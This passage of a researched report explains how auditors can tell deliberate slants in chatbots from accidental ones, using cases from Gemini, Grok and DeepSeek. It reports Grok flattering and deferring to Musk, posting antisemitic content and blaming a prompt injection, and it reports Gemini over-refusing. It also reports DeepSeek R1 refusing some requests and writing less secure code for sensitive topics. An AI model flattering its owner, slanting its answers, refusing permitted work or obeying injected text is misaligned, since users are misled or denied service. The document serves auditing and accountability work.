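The measured preference may not be strong enough to have this effect. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 to 0.65 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, converting between the two divides α by 100. With β at 0.1, a common setting, γ would then be about 1.06, which would barely change the probabilities in the example.

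Their test of training stages also points to other causes. They asked versions of the open model Tülu 3 to continue poems, and scored variety as one minus the average similarity. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Most of the loss came before the model had seen any preference data, although the preference stage nearly halved the remaining variety.

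Other studies disagree about how the first step, supervised fine-tuning, affects variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or decrease variety, and that some models' output is more varied than the text it should match.

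Zhang and colleagues could only use prompts to study closed models. They asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models for several answers at once, each with its probability. This method, which they call Verbalized Sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied across open and closed models as asking for one answer at a time. These models can therefore produce much more variety than users see by default.

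That result does not show why the default is narrow. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. In Zhang and colleagues' human ratings, asking for a list of jokes produced most of the improvement, though for poems and stories, asking for probabilities added more. Asking for several answers would increase variety whether raters, fine-tuning examples or pretraining text had narrowed the default.

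An outsider could check whether a closed model's most common answers are also the most probable ones according to an open base model. A match would fit the theory, but an untuned model would also give common answers most often. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would need the closed model's base version and its preference data. The model's developer could adapt the method OpenAI used for goblins by comparing equally good answers to the same request and checking whether the more familiar one gets a higher reward.

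## Hidden instructions and filters in Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek

OpenAI chose to reward a playful style in its GPT-5 models, which had the unintended effect of making them mention goblins. The distinction between causing a result and intending it also matters when people accuse a company of slanting its chatbot's answers on race, politics or its own chief executive. They may mean that something the company did caused the slant, that the company approved the change, or that it wanted the result. Outsiders can sometimes find the cause by studying the answers, but they usually need the company's instructions, records or statements to establish approval or intention.

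System prompts and filters are the easiest way to slant a chatbot's answers deliberately, because a company can change them within minutes, limit them to one subject and leave the model itself unchanged.

### Gemini's images and the DALL-E precedent

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make its image generator, DALL-E 2, show more diverse people. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not describe the method or publish the rates before and after, but the earlier rate can't have been much above 8%, because 12 times 8.3% is 100%.

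Andy Baio, a user, worked out the likely method the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how he got images of people holding signs with words he had not typed, such as "black", "Asian" and "female", and concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts. His inference was strong because the words matched the purpose OpenAI had just announced, and he only had to infer how the company had carried out its decision.

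In February 2024 Google added the ability to generate pictures of people to its Gemini app. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of a Black woman as a US founding father and of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced them, and a user who asked for racially diverse soldiers could have got the same picture. Users also found that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

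Platformer attributed both problems to Gemini rewriting users' prompts to add diversity. That explanation fits the product's design, because Gemini passed its own version of each request to a separate image model, Imagen 2, as Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes. Platformer's writer had also seen ChatGPT edit his prompts in this way before sending them to DALL-E 3.

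On 23 February, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He described the refusals as a separate fault, in which the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. He did not mention any words added to prompts, and "tuning" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both, so the post did not confirm the mechanism that outsiders had inferred.

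An outsider with direct access to Imagen 2 could have tested that mechanism. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures of "a firefighter" showed a white man when requested directly from Imagen 2, but only 30 of 100 did when requested through Gemini. If both used the same version of Imagen 2, something Gemini added would account for the difference. If "a white firefighter" gave the same results both ways, the addition would apply only to requests that didn't specify race, as OpenAI's technique did.

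Google's policy was thus to produce varied images for general requests, while the soldiers were a side effect that it said it did not want. Google had an obvious motive to say so, but the claim is plausible because the pictures embarrassed the company and it soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people at all. According to NPR (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and promised changes to product guidelines and testing. His statement acknowledged biased output but did not imply that Google had wanted it.

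### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a private chatbot and as an account that answers publicly on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company removed it. The wording makes clear both what caused the skew and what the employee intended. The claim that the company had not approved the change rests on Babuschkin's word.

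On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk had promoted. One reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The episode lasted a few hours. xAI then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reported that the person responsible had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not name them.

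Outsiders could have come close to this explanation without xAI's help. Training text might make a model mention South Africa too often, but it would not make the subject appear in replies about baseball, animals and taxes one morning and vanish the same day, so something in the running service must have changed. Outsiders could not tell from the replies alone whether it was the prompt, the software or the version of the model. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts only after the incident, so there was no public record to check. Outsiders also cannot verify that the change was unauthorised, but even if it was, somebody at the company wanted Grok to talk about this subject.

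**July 2025.** On 8 July Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". By then xAI had published its prompts, and the published text included a new line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Many people blamed that line. xAI later blamed a different set of instructions, which it said a software update had switched back on by mistake. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time of the first change, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI on the second:

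| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to its published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | The update reactivates old instructions |
| 8 July | Grok publishes the antisemitic posts |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | The update ends after 16 hours |

Both changes came before the posts and pushed Grok in the same direction, so timing cannot show which one caused them. The reactivated instructions told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this wording never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. An outsider who compared the published versions before and after the incident would have found a suspicious change but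 missed the one xAI blamed.

Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That could be true alongside either of the others, since some of the worst posts were answers to leading questions.

xAI published the "politically incorrect" line itself, so it had clearly approved that change. It described the reactivation as an accident. Neither change shows that the company wanted praise for Hitler. It removed the line on 8 July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, but the prompt for the next model, Grok 4, included it again within days, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated. A willingness to offend was therefore xAI's policy, and the antisemitism was at least a foreseeable risk of it.

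On 19 November 2025, Grok's account on X was rating Musk fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to manipulate the chatbot. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, he did not explain how such simple questions could be adversarial, or why the praise began within days of Grok 4.1's release. xAI deleted many of the posts and gave no other explanation.

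One user ran a small audit study, asking Grok whether population decline had caused the fall of Rome and attributing the idea to Musk in one version and to Bill Gates in the other. Grok agreed with Musk and told the user that Gates was wrong, according to screenshots described in Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*. The design is good, but a single answer to each version cannot show how often Grok would respond this way.

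The praise seemed to be limited to X. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the private chatbot preferred James's physique when a journalist asked it the James question. xAI had updated its published prompts three days earlier, but nothing in them explained the praise, and they included a new instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. The cause could have been an unpublished instruction, the new model's training or the other posts that Grok reads on X before it replies. Nobody outside xAI can say whether anyone authorised a change that caused the praise. People shared the funniest answers, which may have made the praise look more uniform than it was.

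Published prompts are still useful because outsiders can run the same questions under the old and new versions. The Decoder describes a New York Times analysis that found xAI's prompt changes had moved many of Grok's political answers to the right, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. System prompts can shift a model's answers quickly and with little effort, but they do not fully override what it learned in training.

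### A bias towards Musk without an instruction

When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". An instruction to follow its owner's views seemed the obvious explanation.

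Willison read the system prompt and found no such instruction. He guessed that Grok used Musk's views to guide its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When the question was changed from "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides instead of a one-word choice. This fits his guess, because the second question is not about Grok's own opinion.

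Four days later xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (Willison, *xAI*). The company also said that deferring to Musk was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the model itself (The Decoder, 2025). xAI had an interest in this explanation, but Willison had already reached it independently.

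An auditor who first read the prompt after that fix would have seen Musk's name and might have taken it as proof of favouritism, although the line was meant to prevent favouritism. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins could mislead in the same way, because the company wrote it to suppress a habit the model already had.

### Web search and unseen text in 2026

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination, then attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch". In a prompt injection, text from a user or a web page acts as an instruction from the company. The behaviour was sudden and concerned one person, much like the incidents of 2025, but xAI is unlikely to have ordered an attack on its founder. Grok's explanation is weak evidence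 of the cause, because chatbots' accounts of their own behaviour are often unreliable.

Convovo's test of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections came closer to separating possible causes. Besides OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, the researchers tested Grok 4.7 through its API, and it recommended the Republican in 92%. They then repeated 30 races without web search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports these results:

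| Without web search | Democrat | Republican | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, concluded that GPT's choice was already in its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it used. In the full test, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

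The result shows that Grok's Republican choices depended on search, but not why Grok chose those sources. Training, xAI's search software or a hidden instruction could each have led Grok to them. GPT preferred Democrats even without search, but hidden instructions could in principle have contributed to that too.

The researchers also found that one request to Grok's API contained about 1,240 tokens that they had not written and could neither see nor remove. That is enough for several pages of short instructions, but it is also about what a company might need to describe the search tools to the model. An auditor can tell from a count of hidden tokens that the provider added something, and could watch the count for changes, but can't learn from it what the added text contains.

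### Separating DeepSeek's filter from its training

Outsiders can investigate the Chinese company DeepSeek more thoroughly because it publishes its models' weights as well as offering an app and an API. They can ask the same questions through the app, through the API and of a downloaded model. The downloaded model runs on their own computer, where DeepSeek cannot filter its answers or add instructions.

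In January 2025, Wired compared DeepSeek's R1 model in the company's app with copies running elsewhere. When a reporter asked the app how the Chinese authorities treat journalists who cover sensitive subjects, R1 began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. Before it had finished, the text disappeared and was replaced by a short message suggesting a conversation about maths, coding and logic instead. A model cannot delete text already on the user's screen, so separate software must have done it. Copies of R1 running outside DeepSeek's service answered more of the sensitive questions, but some of their answers still followed the Chinese government's positions because that slant was in the model's weights.

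The pattern across the three routes suggests where a restriction is:

| App | DeepSeek's API | Downloaded weights | Likely location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks or deletes the answer | Answers | Answers | A filter or instruction in the app |
| Blocks | Returns an error | Answers | A filter on the company's servers |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The model's training |

Several layers can restrict the same subject, and simple subtraction then understates the filter. Let D be the share of questions that get no answer in the app, and R the share that the downloaded model refuses. A filter can only remove answers that the model would otherwise have given, so the share of those it removes is

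F = (D − R) / (1 − R).

Suppose the app leaves 90 of 100 questions unanswered and the downloaded model refuses 40. The model would have answered 60, but only 10 answers reach the user, so the outer layers removed 50 of the 60, or 83%. The app's system prompt may account for some of those 50. The auditor can estimate its share only by finding out what the prompt contains or by comparing the app with the API.

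The calculation is valid only if all three routes run the same model. DeepSeek can update its app without publishing new weights, and a compressed copy may answer differently from the original. Many of the small models people download as R1 are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. A refusal by a Qwen version could come from Alibaba's training.

Finding a restriction in the weights does not show which stage of training put it there. DeepSeek publishes both R1 and its base model, so researchers can compare the two, as Bladon and Bent did with other model families. With OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, outsiders can compare only the app with the API, and the differences in moderation between ChatGPT's app and API do not show which layer is responsible.

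DeepSeek's motive for filtering political content is easier to establish than most, because Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power or national unity. A filter on questions about the Communist Party is therefore deliberate, whether or not DeepSeek's staff would have wanted one without the rules.

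### Sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Its researchers ran a downloaded copy of the R1 model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. They gave it 50 programming tasks, each with 121 variations in the description of the customer or the setting, and repeated every prompt five times. Some variations mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

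Without such words, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, though the two figures imply 43%. With 250 answers per variation, 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would produce. CrowdStrike highlighted this rate out of 121 variations, so chance probably exaggerates it somewhat. Testing the same wording on new tasks would give a fairer estimate.

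R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, R1 often planned the whole program before refusing to write it. There was no filter outside the model, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

CrowdStrike had no direct evidence of the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggested that training the model to follow China's political rules had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its programming. When narrow training affects unrelated behaviour in this way, researchers call it emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the refusals could be close to what DeepSeek intended, and the insecure code an unintended side effect of the same training. An auditor could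 test the explanation by comparing R1 with its base model and with copies of the base model given only the political training.

### Signs of a deliberate policy

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears when a company has made a deliberate change than when it hasn't. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(sign | deliberate change) / P(sign | no deliberate change).

Suppose an auditor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a company ordered a skew. The skew might start suddenly in 80% of cases with such an order and in 40% without one, because software faults and model updates are sudden too. A sudden start would therefore raise the odds only to 1 to 2. An auditor might find an instruction that demanded the skew and was active at the time in 60% of deliberate cases and 3% of others. Finding one would multiply the odds by 20, to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. These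 rates are invented, and combining them this way is valid only if the two signs occur independently of each other both among deliberate cases and among the others, which is often not true in practice.

| Sign | Case where it pointed to a deliberate change | Case where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset | Grok's off-topic replies in May 2025 | Grok's outburst in August 2026 |
| Narrow topic | Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump | Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts |
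| Identical wording | DeepSeek's replacement messages | One set of lottery numbers in 96% of a GPT model's answers |
| Difference between routes | DeepSeek's app and its weights | Ordinary gaps in accuracy between apps and APIs |
| Published instructions | The "politically incorrect" line | The line telling Grok to ignore Musk's views |
| Admission | Google's account of its tuning | Musk's "adversarial prompting" |

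Public complaints alone cannot show that a behaviour began suddenly, because people start asking a chatbot about a subject once it has gone viral. Saved answers to a fixed set of prompts would show whether the behaviour was new or people had only just noticed it.

Results on one narrow topic are hard to interpret without results on similar topics. If a chatbot praises Musk, the auditor should ask the same questions about other chief executives, including the heads of rival AI companies. Praise for all of them would suggest general flattery. Praise for Musk alone still wouldn't prove that there is a hidden instruction, because it could come from the model's own reasoning about who owns it.

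Identical wording is stronger evidence of a hidden instruction or filter when the sentence is unusual, appears in reply to very different questions and replaces an answer the model has already started. Models repeat themselves so often that a stock phrase is weak evidence on its own. A company can also instruct a model without fixing its wording, as seems to have happened in May 2025, when Grok's replies raised the same subject in different words.

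Published instructions are more useful as evidence if the auditor can run the model with and without them. But the published text may be incomplete or out of date, so a prompt that contains nothing suspicious does not rule out hidden instructions.

Companies' admissions are most convincing when they are specific and damaging to the company. In its statement about May 2025, xAI gave a time, a component and a type of change, and revealed a weakness in its own controls. Blaming an unauthorised person was less damaging to xAI, so that part of the statement deserves less weight. An admission also covers only what it describes, so Raghavan's account of Google's tuning is not an admission that Google wanted inaccurate history.

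### The Missouri letters

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to suggest that their chatbots might be deceiving consumers. His evidence was a test by a conservative website, which asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last and one declined to rank them. The Verge pointed out that the one that declined was Microsoft's Copilot, yet Bailey's letter to Microsoft accused it of ranking Trump last.

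The test collected only one answer from each chatbot, so it could not show what any of them usually said. If the five chatbots that gave a ranking had ordered the presidents at random, at least three would have put Trump last about 6% of the time. Random order is also the wrong comparison, because the chatbots had learned from overlapping text that includes a great deal of criticism of Trump, and could have agreed for that reason without any company's involvement. There is no agreed ranking of presidents on antisemitism to use in judging whether an answer is skewed.

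Repeating the question a thousand times would have fixed only the first of these problems. Bailey could not point to a date when the answers changed, a difference between routes, an instruction or an admission. The disagreement between chatbots was mild evidence against an industry-wide policy. He demanded internal documents about any deliberate shaping of the answers, which could have settled the matter, but he made the accusation before seeing them.

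In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission took up a similar theory in a statement that treats ideologically skewed AI answers as a possible deception of consumers. A critical opinion piece in The New Republic notes that the statement gives only one example of a company that might be "tempted" to distort its answers. That example comes from a Fox News story about a paper that one Anthropic employee wrote in 2023. The paper is not evidence of how Claude answers political questions or of any instruction from Anthropic, though it may show what the employee believes. The statement mentions xAI, whose staff had confirmed an instruction to shield Musk and Trump from criticism, only in a footnote about how companies advertise their accuracy.
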